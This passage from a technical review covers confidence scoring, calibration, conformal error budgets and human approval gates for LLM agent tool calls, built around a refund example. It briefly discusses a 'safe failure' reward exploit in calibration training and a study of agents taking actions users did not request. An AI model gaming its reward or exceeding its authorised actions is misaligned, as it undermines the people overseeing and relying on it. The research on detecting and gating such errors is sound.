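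They trained the classifier on 1,500 calls to 50 tools, marked as correct only if they exactly matched the reference call, and tested it on another 750. For comparison, they recalibrated the token product alone by dividing its scale into 25 bins and replacing each score with the share of training calls in its bin that were correct. If 40% of the training calls between 0.56 and 0.60 were correct, a refund call with a product of 0.58 would get a score of 0.40.

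The table shows smoothed calibration error, where lower is better. The MICE figures are for the method's best classifier, a random forest that averages the votes of 1,000 decision trees.

| Model | Token product | Recalibrated product | MICE | MICE on unseen tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.184 | 0.041 | 0.040 | 0.065 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.229 | 0.050 | 0.032 | 0.050 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.312 | 0.036 | 0.041 | 0.061 |

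Recalibration removed most of the error, and MICE did not improve on it significantly. MICE helped more than recalibration in deciding which calls to run, especially when mistakes were serious. This makes sense because its extra features can separate two calls with the same token product, which recalibration scores identically.

For the last column, the researchers trained 50 classifiers, each with one tool left out, and tested each on the missing tool. MICE lost its advantage and did about as well as recalibrated products that had used examples of every tool. A team that adds a new tool can therefore expect little benefit from the layers until it has collected examples. It might not need many, because MICE with 300 training calls in total already chose which calls to run better than the best recalibration method did with all 1,500.

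There is only weak evidence that correct calls form gradually across the model's layers. Drafts from some layers were slightly more similar to the final call when that call was correct, but the classifier's weights showed no clear pattern across layers. The token product was the most important feature, about three times as important as any other in the random forest.

The token product was overconfident in this test and underconfident in the one by Ye and colleagues, though both studies used small open models. A developer therefore can't reuse a correction from a published study and has to calibrate the score on calls to the agent's own tools.

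### Detecting errors in a single pass

MICE needs a draft from every layer and a second model to compare them. *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster detector that uses only the last layer. As the model writes a call, the detector records the hidden state at the first token of the tool's name, the average over the argument tokens, and the state at the closing bracket. A small neural network uses these to estimate the probability that the call is wrong, without the main model having to generate anything twice.

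The researchers tested the detector on three open models with calls from the Glaive dataset, a public collection of synthetic conversations that use tools. The tasks included arithmetic, loans, health measurements, carbon footprints and shopping discounts. A call counted as wrong if its tool or arguments didn't match the reference. The detector correctly classified 72.7% to 86.4% of the calls, depending on the model, but these figures are less impressive given the number of wrong calls.

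| Model | Share of calls that were wrong | Detector's accuracy | Accuracy if it approved every call | Wrong calls caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 24% | 86% | 76% | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43% | 73% | 57% | 61% |
| Qwen-7B | 17% | 74% | 83% | 62% |

On Qwen, only 34% of the detector's warnings were correct. Approving every call would have been more accurate than using the detector, although it would have caught no mistakes. The paper describes a test set of 20% of the calls, but its published results for two models cover all 2,411 calls. Those results may therefore include calls the detector was trained on, which would make it look better than it is.

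Two methods that compared three repeated answers were 94% to 95% accurate. The paper claims that its detector catches more hallucinations than these methods, but the figures it uses for the detector are averages over correct and wrong calls. The detector's real advantage is speed, since on wrong calls alone it caught more than the other methods on Qwen (62% against about 45%) but fewer on GPT-OSS-20B (53% against 79%) and Llama (61% against 73%).

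#### Simpler probes on more models

Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, tested a simpler detector, a linear probe, on a wider range of models. The probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results. They trained probes on the last token of each call, at every fifth layer, for 18 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. Their main analysis excludes models that got more than about a fifth of the calls wrong.

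Most probes had an AUROC above 0.80. Probes on the middle and later layers did best, which suggests that Healy and colleagues' choice of the last layer was not ideal. Probes scored about 0.06 higher on the 70-billion-parameter models than on models with around 8 billion parameters. Average token probability also worked better on the larger models, with an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.62 on the smaller ones.

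Each model's test set was 30% of the 750 requests it answered. For the largest models, it contained only about 20 to 35 wrong calls, so the results for any one model are rough. Some errors were wrong data types or unreadable output, which a schema check would catch without a probe.

Wrong values are slightly harder to detect than all errors together. On a larger set of about 35,000 Glaive requests, probes trained only to find wrong values still had AUROCs above 0.90. When a probe was trained on Glaive and tested on BFCL, or the reverse, its best AUROC fell to between 0.70 and 0.75. Part of what a probe learns is evidently specific to its training dataset.

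A probe with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. When set to catch 90% of wrong calls, the later-layer probes also flagged about 34% of correct calls on the largest models and 50% to 60% on the smaller ones. At these rates, a shop that sent every flagged refund to an employee would be reviewing at least a third of its valid refunds.

*Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (Noël, 2026) treats the model's attention as a network that connects tokens, and measures how smoothly the hidden states change across it. On Llama-3.1-8B, a single measurement caught 213 of 217 hallucinated calls, which the paper describes as near-perfect detection. But it must have flagged about 900 of the 1,000 calls, because only 23.6% of the flagged calls were hallucinated, barely more than the 21.7% of all calls. Its AUROC was 0.541, where 0.5 is chance. A combination of five measurements did much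 better on Mistral 7B, with an AUROC of 0.900. The method requires no trained classifier, but the developer needs some labelled calls to choose the measurements and the cut-off.

### When the provider hides the signals

A developer who uses a model through an API gets only the signals that the provider returns. OpenAI's API reference lists token log-probabilities as an optional output for message text but not for tool calls. On the company's developer forum, a post about *GPT-5.1/5.2* reports that the log-probabilities came back empty when the developer enforced a JSON schema, and a reply in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* says that OpenAI has never offered them for its reasoning models. These are users' reports about older models, so a developer should test the current one.

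Constrained decoding can also distort the probabilities. In the earlier example, the grammar ruled out `number`, which raised the probability of `id` from 0.3 to 1. If the software calculates the score after this adjustment, a token that the model gave a low probability looks certain.

Ye and colleagues say they could not test the models that lead the BFCL rankings, because those models either hide their token probabilities or are too large for the researchers' hardware. The largest model in their study has 12 billion parameters, and the largest in the MICE study has 8 billion. The probes worked better on bigger models, but nobody outside the companies that make the strongest models can easily check whether the trend continues in them.

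#### Borrowing another model's probabilities

Zhao and colleagues propose having a second, open model read the same context and the finished call. The harness then calculates a score from the second model's token probabilities. Since the call already exists, the second model only has to read it, which took 0.12 to 0.16 seconds per call with a 14-billion-parameter model on one processor.

The harness can use the second model in several ways. It can ask whether the call is correct and use the probability of "yes", or it can check how likely the second model finds each argument value. Some values are likely whatever the customer writes, so a third score compares the probability of the value with and without the request:

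score = ln P(value | full context) − ln P(value | context without the request)

If the customer typed "refund order A-10482", the second model might give that order number a probability of 0.99 with the request and 0.00001 without it, for a score of about 11.5. If the customer wrote only "refund my last order" and nobody looked up the number, the request should make little difference to the number's probability, so the score should be close to zero. A number from a lookup might also score low, because removing the request leaves the lookup result in the context. The score would then have to be combined with a separate check of the tool results.

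On single calls by three open models, this comparison had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.79 with Qwen3-32B as the second model, 0.07 to 0.28 higher than the agents' stated confidence. The advantage was smaller or absent in some other tests. On multi-step BFCL tasks, the probability of "yes" did only about as well as the same three agents' stated confidence.

### Confidently wrong calls

All these estimators work only to the extent that their signals differ between right and wrong calls. An invented order number should often be easy to detect, because a model without information about the real number will tend to spread probability across many digits. But if the description of `refund_order` includes "A-10482" as a format example, the model might copy it every time with a probability close to 1. The token product and semantic entropy would then both indicate high confidence in the wrong number.

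Zhao and colleagues found that the second model sometimes gave wrong calls higher probabilities than correct ones, because it assigned more probability to an ordinary or default value than to the unusual one that the request needed. In the shop example, it might give a full refund of $59.00 a higher probability than the correct $29.50 for one broken mug. The researchers warn that a developer has to check on labelled calls whether a high score indicates a right or wrong answer, and repeat the check for each kind of task.

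The study's test most like the refund left out information that the tool required. All three confidence scores were close to chance on these tasks. The AUROC was 0.517 for the second model's probability of "yes", 0.573 for its probabilities of the argument values, and 0.528 for the agent's stated confidence. A trained combination of the second model's two scores reached 0.697 on the tasks where the agent supplied arguments. The study didn't measure the agent's own token probabilities, which might do better.

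Stated confidence may be no more reliable over longer tasks. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) found that it did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far.

Zhao and colleagues limit their claims to calls that a reader could judge from the context. If an agent copies the newest order number from a lookup with a probability of 0.99, that probability reflects how easy the number was to copy, and the customer may still have meant a different order.

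## Using confidence to decide whether a call runs

If a refund call has a confidence score of 0.85, whether the harness should issue the refund also depends on the cost of a wrong refund, the value of a correct one, and whether the agent can ask the customer first.

### Setting the threshold

Subramani and colleagues calculate the confidence cut-off from the values of four outcomes. The table shows their high-risk setting, where a wrong call does nine times as much harm as a correct call does good.

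| | The call is correct | The call is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The harness runs it | 1 | −9 |
| The harness blocks it | 0 | 0 |

If the score p is calibrated, running the call is worth this much on average:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−9) = 10p − 9

Blocking the call is worth 0, so the harness should run it only when p is above 0.9. For any four values, the threshold is:

threshold = (N − W) / ((C − M) + (N − W))

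Here C is the value of running a correct call, W of running a wrong one, M of blocking a correct one and N of blocking a wrong one. The shop gains N − W by blocking a wrong call and C − M by running a correct one. The threshold falls to 0.5 if a wrong call loses 1, and to 0.1 if it loses 1/9. The error penalty of t/(1 − t) that Kalai and colleagues proposed gives the same thresholds.

A shop therefore needs a different threshold for each tool. A mistaken `find_orders` call wastes only a moment, so a low score is enough, while `refund_order` needs a high one. Subramani and colleagues add that the values often depend on the arguments too. A wrong refund of $590 costs more than one of $59, so the threshold should rise with the amount.

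The formula assumes calibrated scores. If calls scored 0.92 are right only 80% of the time, the harness will run them all and lose an average of 1 per call.

### Asking the customer

Subramani and colleagues mention clarifying questions but leave them out of the formula. We can add them with some arithmetic that isn't in their paper. Suppose a question costs 0.2 in the customer's time and always leads to the right call. Asking is then worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, whatever the agent's confidence. Running the call straight away is better only if:

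10p − 9 > 0.8, so p > 0.98

Being able to ask the customer raises the confidence threshold for running the call from 0.9 to 0.98. Asking is also better than doing nothing at every level of confidence, because asking has a value of 0.8 and doing nothing has a value of 0. If the value of asking fell to 0.5, for example because the customer had to search through old emails, the threshold would be 0.95.

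Customers sometimes give wrong answers. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on personalised agents, proves that an agent with two options should ask when its chance of being wrong exceeds the cost of asking plus the chance that the answer is wrong. The rule sets the difference between a right and a wrong outcome to 1. That difference is 10 in the refund example, so a cost of 0.2 becomes 0.02. If customers pick the wrong order 1% of the time, the agent should ask whenever its chance of error is above 3%, which lowers the threshold to 0.97. The shop would have to measure how accurate its customers' answers are, because the proof doesn't show this.

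#### Choosing a question

A question is useful only if the answer could change what the agent does. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, calculate a question's value like this:

value of a question = Σ_y P(y) × V(after answer y) − V(now)

V is the average value of the best available action, and P(y) is the probability of answer y. The agent asks the question with the highest value, but only if that value exceeds the penalty for asking.

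In the earlier case, an agent has narrowed "my last order" down to two orders and gives one of them a 60% chance. Refunding that order is worth −3 on average, so the best action without asking is to do nothing, which is worth 0. Asking "Which of these two orders do you mean?" raises the value to 1, a gain well above the 0.2 deducted for asking. Asking why the customer is unhappy has zero value by this formula if the answer wouldn't change the refund.

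In the researchers' version, a language model estimates the probability of each possible goal and answer. The agent asks only yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions, which keeps the calculation manageable. The researchers tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

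One test mixed animal guessing, where a correct answer earned 1 point, with diagnosis, where it earned 10. When asking a question carried a small penalty, the method scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best confidence threshold shared by both tasks. The result is mainly evidence against ignoring the stakes, since a threshold set separately for each task might have done better. The method's probabilities are also a language model's own estimates, which a shop would have to calibrate like any other score.

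#### Choosing when to ask

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) adds a component that asks the user a question only after a tool call fails because information is missing. A silent failure, such as a refund of the wrong order, would never trigger the question, so a refund agent has to decide before making the call whether to ask.

Asking only at the end of a long task is also inefficient, because the user may have to undo several steps. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports an experiment with 48 participants in which confirming steps along the way reduced completion time by 13.54% compared with a single confirmation at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. For a refund, the best time to ask is probably after the agent has called `find_orders`. The lookup requires nothing from the customer and may make the question unnecessary. If a question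 is still needed, the agent can offer a choice between two named products instead of asking for an order number.

### What confidence gates achieve

Subramani and colleagues call the average value of a gate's decisions its expected tool-calling utility. A gate that never runs a call scores 0, so 0 is a natural minimum standard. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B on 750 test calls.

| Score that the gate uses | Wrong call costs 1/9 | Wrong call costs 1 | Wrong call costs 9 |
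|---|---|---|---|
| Token product | 0.240 | −0.129 | −0.579 |
| Product recalibrated with bins | 0.229 | 0.017 | 0.000 |
| Product recalibrated with a smooth curve | 0.239 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| MICE, logistic regression | 0.239 | 0.051 | 0.000 |
| MICE, random forest | 0.248 | 0.072 | 0.023 |
| MICE, random forest, on unseen tools | 0.233 | 0.051 | −0.008 |

When the penalty for a wrong call is small, all six gates do about equally well, because running almost every call is close to the best policy. When the penalty is 9, three of them score exactly 0, the same as never acting. The uncalibrated token product scores much lower because it is overconfident. With Llama-3.2-3B, it averaged −1.528 per request.

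Only the random forest version of MICE gains value in the last column, and the gain is small. Its score of 0.023 over 750 calls equals the value of about 17 correct calls. The low-risk scores suggest the model got roughly 32% of its calls right, so a perfect gate would have scored about 0.32 in every column. MICE therefore captured about 7% of the available value in the high-risk setting. It lost value with all three models on tools missing from its classifier's training data, so a shop should not use such a score to approve calls to a new payment tool.

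With a more accurate agent, more of the calls reaching any gate would be correct. Ye and colleagues measured how accuracy changes when the harness refuses the 30% of requests with the least certain calls. They calculated each call's certainty as the product of the probabilities of its meaningful tokens. On requests with one available tool and one necessary call, accuracy among the remaining calls rose from just under 92% to 96%. On the hardest type of request, which needs several calls and includes irrelevant tools, it rose from 79% to 86%.

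Those percentages don't count the correct results lost to refusals. Out of 100 of the hardest requests, 21 would go wrong without a gate. If the gate refuses 30, about 10 of the remaining 70 go wrong. The gate has therefore stopped about 11 wrong results and 19 correct ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong result does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as a correct result does good.

If each mistake counts as a loss of 9, the gate reduces the total loss on those 100 requests from 110 to about 28, but the loss would be zero if the agent never acted. To do at least as well, the shop would have to refuse more requests, ask more questions or use a better model. Ye and colleagues tested only small models, so a current frontier agent would probably start with higher accuracy.

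### Working to an error budget

A shop may find it hard to put a value on every outcome but easy to decide that at most 5% of its automatic refunds may be wrong. Conformal risk control chooses a threshold to meet such an error budget and attaches a statistical guarantee. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, describes a version that works as follows:

1. The developer collects a calibration set of past calls, each with a confidence score and a label of correct or wrong. It must not include calls that helped to train the score.
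2. The developer chooses the error budget a, such as 5%, and a small probability δ that the guarantee may fail, such as 10%.
3. The software starts with the strictest threshold and finds the calls that would have run. It calculates their error rate and adds a safety margin. If the total is within the budget, it tries the next lower threshold. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed.
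4. The harness runs new calls that score at or above that threshold and refuses the rest.

The simplest safety margin depends only on δ and on n, the number of calibration calls that would have run:

margin = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

With δ at 10% and 400 calls, the margin is 6.1 percentage points. That exceeds the 5% budget, so no threshold could pass even if all 400 calls were correct. The shop would need 600 calls without an error, or 2,000 calls with at most 45 errors. Kotte also tests a margin that shrinks when the errors vary little. Under that margin, a threshold could pass with up to 6 errors in 400 calls.

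If a threshold passes, there is at least a 90% chance that the true error rate among executed calls is within the budget. This holds whatever score the shop uses, although a bad score leads to more refusals. The guarantee assumes that future calls are independent draws from the same mix as the calibration calls.

Many systems can't meet a strict budget. Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and budget on tasks such as answering questions and extracting data. With strict budgets, the best of three methods found an acceptable threshold in only 80 of them. The tasks did not include tool calls, but the same arithmetic applies to those.

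#### The minimum number of refusals

The main reason for those failures was that the models made too many errors to begin with. Let m be the share of all proposed calls that are wrong, and r the share that the harness runs. To meet the budget, at most a × r of all calls can be both executed and wrong. The refused calls make up 1 − r of the total, and at best all of them are wrong. So:

m ≤ a × r + (1 − r)

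Rearranging this gives a lower limit on refusals:

share refused ≥ (m − a) / (1 − a)

If 20% of an agent's calls are wrong and at most 5% of the calls that run may be wrong, the harness must refuse at least 0.15/0.95 = 15.8% of all calls. Out of 1,000 calls, a perfect gate would refuse 158 wrong ones and run the other 842, including 42 wrong ones. No confidence score can meet the 5% limit with fewer refusals, however much calibration data is collected. If the agent's error rate is already below the limit, the minimum refusal rate is zero.

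A gate that uses real confidence scores has to refuse many more requests than a perfect gate, which would refuse only those that lead to errors. In the hardest task type that Ye and colleagues tested, a perfect gate could have cut the error rate from 21% to 14% by refusing about 8 of every 100 requests, but the actual gate had to refuse 30.

A developer should also check what an error budget is a percentage of. Kotte counts errors among the calls that run. Other versions count errors among all requests and treat each refusal as harmless. Under that definition, a gate could run 100 of 1,000 proposed refunds, get 50 of them wrong and still meet a 5% budget. A shop that wants to limit errors among the refunds it pays should use Kotte's definition.

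### When the guarantee misleads

#### Wrong labels

The guarantee covers whatever the calibration labels count as an error. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, tested this on systems that turn questions into database queries. Each system wrote 50 candidate queries per question, grouped those that returned the same result, and used the size of the largest group as its confidence. The researchers set a confidence threshold meant to limit errors to 10% of all questions.

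The usual labels come from running the query on one database and comparing its result with a reference query's. A wrong query can pass this test by luck. For example, "the newest order" and "the most expensive order" return the same row if the newest order is also the most expensive. When two database experts judged the answers without seeing the labels, they put the error rates at 20.0% and 17.2% for the two models they checked, instead of 10%.

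Stricter automatic labels did not solve the problem. The researchers also compared queries on several databases at once, which catches more accidental matches. But the experts still judged 15% to 18% of the answers that passed this test to be wrong, and they judged that most of the answers that failed it were not wrong. An estimated 17.5% of the questions had faulty reference queries.

A shop could easily make a similar mistake by labelling a refund as correct whenever nobody complained. Customers refunded for the wrong order may not notice or mind. It is safer to have an employee label a random sample of refunds by comparing them with the conversations.

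#### Rare, risky arguments

An overall error budget can also hide a high error rate among the arguments that matter most. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) sorts arguments into types, such as the target of an action and the content of a message. Targets made up about 12% of the arguments in its data. A 1% error budget over 1,000 arguments allows 10 errors, and if all 10 fall among the 120 targets, the error rate for targets is about 8%.

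The same could happen to an agent that writes many emails and issues a few refunds. Hundreds of harmless subject lines would keep the average low while the agent regularly refunded the wrong orders.

The researchers' answer is to give each type its own budget and threshold. For a type with n labelled examples, they choose the most permissive threshold that satisfies:

(errors let through + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ budget

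With 299 order numbers and a 1% budget, at most 2 errors can pass the threshold. Even with no errors, the left side is 1/(n + 1), so a 1% budget requires at least 99 examples. Rare types often have fewer. Login credentials, for example, appeared at most 22 times in any of the study's calibration sets, which is too few for any budget below about 4%. Rahman and colleagues combine such types into one group, but an average over that group can again hide errors in one type.

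#### Changing tools and users

A threshold also goes out of date when new calls stop resembling the calibration set. Before the holidays, for example, many customers place several orders in a week, so "my last order" is more often ambiguous. A score of 0.95 may then correspond to a lower success rate than it did in the summer. A new tool or a model update can have the same effect.

Kotte measured this by setting thresholds on one dataset and applying them to another, in cases where the model's error rate was above the budget. With the transferred thresholds, the error rate still exceeded the budget in 14 of 16 transfers. Adjusting the threshold after each outcome did not reduce that number at any of seven adjustment speeds. The adjustment worked much better for gradual change, cutting violations from 60% to 4% in a test over time.

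Another method in the study, which monitors results continuously, correctly did not certify any of the 16 transfers. But it requires a label showing whether each proposed answer was right, including the answers the system withheld. A shop normally learns the outcome only of refunds it pays. The shop could have employees label a few withheld calls each week, and suspend automatic refunds after a major change until it has enough new labels to recalibrate.

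### Combining evidence and confidence in one gate

An evidence check and a confidence score catch partly different mistakes. If the agent confidently copies A-10482 from an example in the tool's description, an evidence check can still find that no order record supports it. If the customer's request is ambiguous, the call may pass the evidence check because every value has a source in the records, but the confidence score can still be low because the agent's probability is split between two orders.

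The evidence check and the confidence score are unlikely to fail independently when the agent and the checking model read the same conversation and may have learned from similar text. If both misread "my last order" in the same way, the wrong refund can get past both checks. Multiplying the two error rates can therefore understate how many wrong calls get through. Suppose the evidence check misses 10% of wrong calls and the confidence score misses 20%. Multiplying gives 2%, but that figure is correct only if the misses are independent.

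Without independence, the combined miss rate could be anywhere from 0% to 10%, so as many as 20 of 200 wrong refunds might get through instead of 4. If the evidence check blocks 15% of correct calls and the score blocks 10%, requiring both to approve will block between 15% and 25% of correct calls. The shop can find the real figures only by running both checks on the same labelled calls and counting how often both are wrong about the same call.

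In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) compared semantic entropy with a probe trained to predict whether an answer is correct, using four small models on factual questions. The two signals partly overlapped, with correlations from 0.34 to 0.54, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means an identical ranking.

Many wrong answers had an entropy of zero because the model gave the same wrong answer every time. The probe often gave these a higher risk than correct answers that also had zero entropy. The researchers combined the signals with logistic regression, which for a refund would look like this:

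p = σ(b + w₁ × evidence score + w₂ × confidence score)

Here σ converts the total into a probability, and the software fits b, w₁ and w₂ to past calls with known outcomes. Fitting the weights together means a signal that mostly repeats the other can be given less weight. The combination generally ranked answers better than entropy alone and came closer to the chosen error targets, but it did not reliably improve on semantic entropy for the hardest set of medical questions. The study doesn't cover tool calls or evidence checks, so the gain for a refund agent could be larger or smaller.

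Exact database checks should stay outside this formula. Otherwise a high confidence score could outweigh the fact that an order belongs to someone else. The table shows a complete gate for `refund_order`, using the thresholds from the earlier example.

| What the harness finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| The order doesn't exist, belongs to someone else or isn't eligible | Refuses the call and tells the agent why |
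| An argument has no supporting evidence | Blocks the call and tells the agent to look up the value or ask |
| Every argument has support, and p is above 0.98 | Runs the refund |
| Every argument has support, but p is 0.98 or lower | Asks the customer to confirm the order and amount |
| The customer doesn't reply | Runs the refund if p is above 0.9, and otherwise passes it to an employee |

The agent's original call would stop at the first or second row, depending on whether A-10482 is a real order. If the agent then called `find_orders` and found that the customer had only one recent order, the combined score might be 0.99, and the refund would run without the agent asking the customer anything. If a second order had arrived yesterday, the score should be much lower, and the agent would ask the customer to choose between the two orders.

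### When a person makes the decision

The last row assumes that an employee will notice a wrong refund. Reviewers often miss mistakes, especially after approving many correct requests.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user to approve each command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

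The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also used the results to argue for replacing manual approval with an automatic check. Even so, the catch rates are low enough to affect the design of a gate. Suppose the shop sends an employee refunds to review that are 80% likely to be right, and a wrong one costs 9. The employee would have to catch more than 56% of the wrong refunds for review to be better than refusing every refund, even without counting the employee's time. At a catch rate of 13.6%, the shop would lose about 0.76 per refund.

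Reviewers also seem to become less thorough over a longer period. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people who reviewed agent-written code approved more of it over time and wrote 28% fewer comments. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments, which suggests that they were checking less, though some reviewers may have had good reason to trust the agent more.

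Asking less often doesn't necessarily fix this. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group decided on each action individually, while another first set rules to allow, forbid or ask about each kind of action. The rules reduced the average number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but the group using them blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the unrequested actions when the agent asked.

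Reviewers also need enough information in the request to judge the call. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the request showed a command without explaining its effect. An employee who sees only `refund_order(order_id="A-10482", amount=59.00)` has little to check. The shop should show the product, the delivery date and the customer's own words next to the proposed refund.

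Better presentation has limits, however. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate. The effort of disagreeing may be another obstacle. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra work. If approving a refund takes one click and rejecting it requires a written explanation, employees will probably approve too many.

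Employees are more likely to stay alert if the gate sends them a few doubtful cases instead of every refund. Claude Code users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Plans leave more room for disagreement, so the gap doesn't prove that users read them more carefully. The shop could test its reviewers by occasionally inserting refunds it knows are wrong, with payment disabled, and measuring how many they catch.

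The shop should not treat employees' approvals as proof that the refunds were correct. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or time pressure. If the shop used the approvals as calibration labels, every wrong refund that a tired employee approved would count as a correct call, and the next threshold would be too low.

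## How tool results and long tasks distort confidence

A refund gate relies on calibrated confidence scores, but most studies tested such scores on single answers or single calls. In a longer task, the agent reads tool results before it writes the next call, and both those results and its own earlier mistakes can change how confident it is.

### Search and code affect confidence differently

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, under three conditions: without a tool, with a tool and instructions for using it, and with a tool after reinforcement learning on tasks that required it. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a Python interpreter for mathematics problems. The model stated its confidence in each final answer.

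The researchers then calculated the mean confidence on incorrect predictions (MCIP):

MCIP = (1/|W|) × Σ_{i in W} p̂ᵢ

Here W is the set of questions that the model got wrong in all three settings, and p̂ᵢ is its stated confidence on question i. Because W is the same in every setting, a change in MCIP can't come from a different set of mistakes. Each table cell gives the MCIP, with accuracy on all questions in brackets.

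| Questions | No tool | Tool, prompting only | Tool, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (search) | 0.879 (15.5%) | 0.901 (34.3%) | 0.948 (43.1%) |
| HotpotQA (search) | 0.859 (18.7%) | 0.911 (22.4%) | 0.967 (27.4%) |
| AIME 2024 (code) | 0.968 (12.2%) | 0.915 (4.4%) | 0.868 (18.2%) |
| AIME 2025 (code) | 0.968 (15.7%) | 0.904 (5.8%) | 0.879 (19.8%) |
| MATH-500 (code) | 0.971 (63.4%) | 0.913 (48.6%) | 0.890 (77.0%) |

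Search made the model more accurate but also more confident when it was wrong. Running code lowered its confidence in wrong answers, even where prompting alone made it less accurate. On Natural Questions, about two-thirds of the rise in confidence came with reinforcement learning, so search alone had a fairly small effect there.

MCIP measures confidence only on wrong answers, so it can rise while overall calibration improves. Without search, the model was right 15.5% of the time and stated a confidence of about 0.88 on its mistakes. If it was similarly confident when it was right, its calibration error was roughly 0.7, compared with 0.528 for the trained search agent. Search may have reduced overall calibration error while making the remaining mistakes harder to detect, which is a problem for a gate that relies on low confidence scores to stop wrong calls.

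### Whether noisy results are the cause

Xuan and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to noise in the search results. They also point to a difference in feedback, since faulty code often returns an error whereas a search nearly always returns something. An agent may treat the act of searching as evidence that its answer is right.

Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment tested neither. The researchers never varied the amount of noise, and they gave the two tools different kinds of questions, which could explain part of the contrast.

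Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, varied the noise, but they tested models that answered from supplied passages rather than agents that searched. Each model received a passage containing the answer, either alone or with two unhelpful passages. Adding irrelevant passages raised the models' average confidence. Adding passages that supported a wrong answer left confidence about the same but raised calibration error by 32% for one model and 35% for another.

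This is better evidence that bad results distort confidence, but the noisy condition also had three passages instead of one. The extra text alone might make a model more confident. Adding two helpful passages in a third condition would have separated the two effects.

Tool results can also make token probabilities misleading. In *AlphaDiana*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) measured token entropy, which is low when a model gives most of its probability to a few next tokens. They tested Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B on difficult mathematics and science questions. Entropy often fell after a tool returned its output, whether the final answer was right or wrong, and some long runs with wrong answers had low average entropy. A shop therefore shouldn't take a drop in entropy after `find_orders` as a sign that the agent has found the right order.

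### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a correct answer and ignores the model's stated confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty based on the Brier score, the squared difference between confidence and outcome:

reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest, at p², when q equals p. A model therefore maximises its average reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that probability as its confidence.

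On HotpotQA questions with the passages supplied, this reward cut calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03. Accuracy was 62.1%, versus 63.0% under the ordinary reward.

Xuan and colleagues had less success when they used the same reward to train search agents. They argue that it allows a "safe failure", in which the agent gives a wrong answer with zero confidence. At q = 0, the agent gains nothing by answering correctly, because a right answer scores 0 (1 − 1), the same as a wrong one.

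Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of being right but states 90% confidence. Its average reward is 0.2 × 0.99 − 0.8 × 0.81 = −0.45. It would get 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, and an average of 0.04 by making an honest attempt with 20% confidence. The honest attempt is the best choice, but its advantage is so small that the agent may not learn it during training.

One remedy is to multiply the Brier penalty by 1/3, so that a right answer always earns at least 2/3. The researchers' own proposal, the Margin-Separated Calibration Reward (MSCR), scores right and wrong answers separately:

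right answer: 1 + β₁ × (1 − (1 − q)²)

wrong answer: −β₂ × q²

The constants β₁ and β₂ set the weight of confidence in each case. The table compares the rewards, with both constants set to 1 for illustration.

| Answer and stated confidence | Brier reward | Brier penalty × 1/3 | MSCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 90% | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.99 |
| Right, 0% | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Wrong, 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, 90% | −0.81 | −0.27 | −0.81 |

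Under MSCR, the honest attempt in the example earns 0.24 on average, six times its advantage under the Brier reward. But β₁ and β₂ need to be equal. If β₂ were twice β₁, an agent with a 50% chance of being right would earn the most by stating 33% confidence.

The next table shows Qwen2.5-3B's results on SimpleQA-verified, a set of factual questions that the researchers did not use in training.

| Training reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
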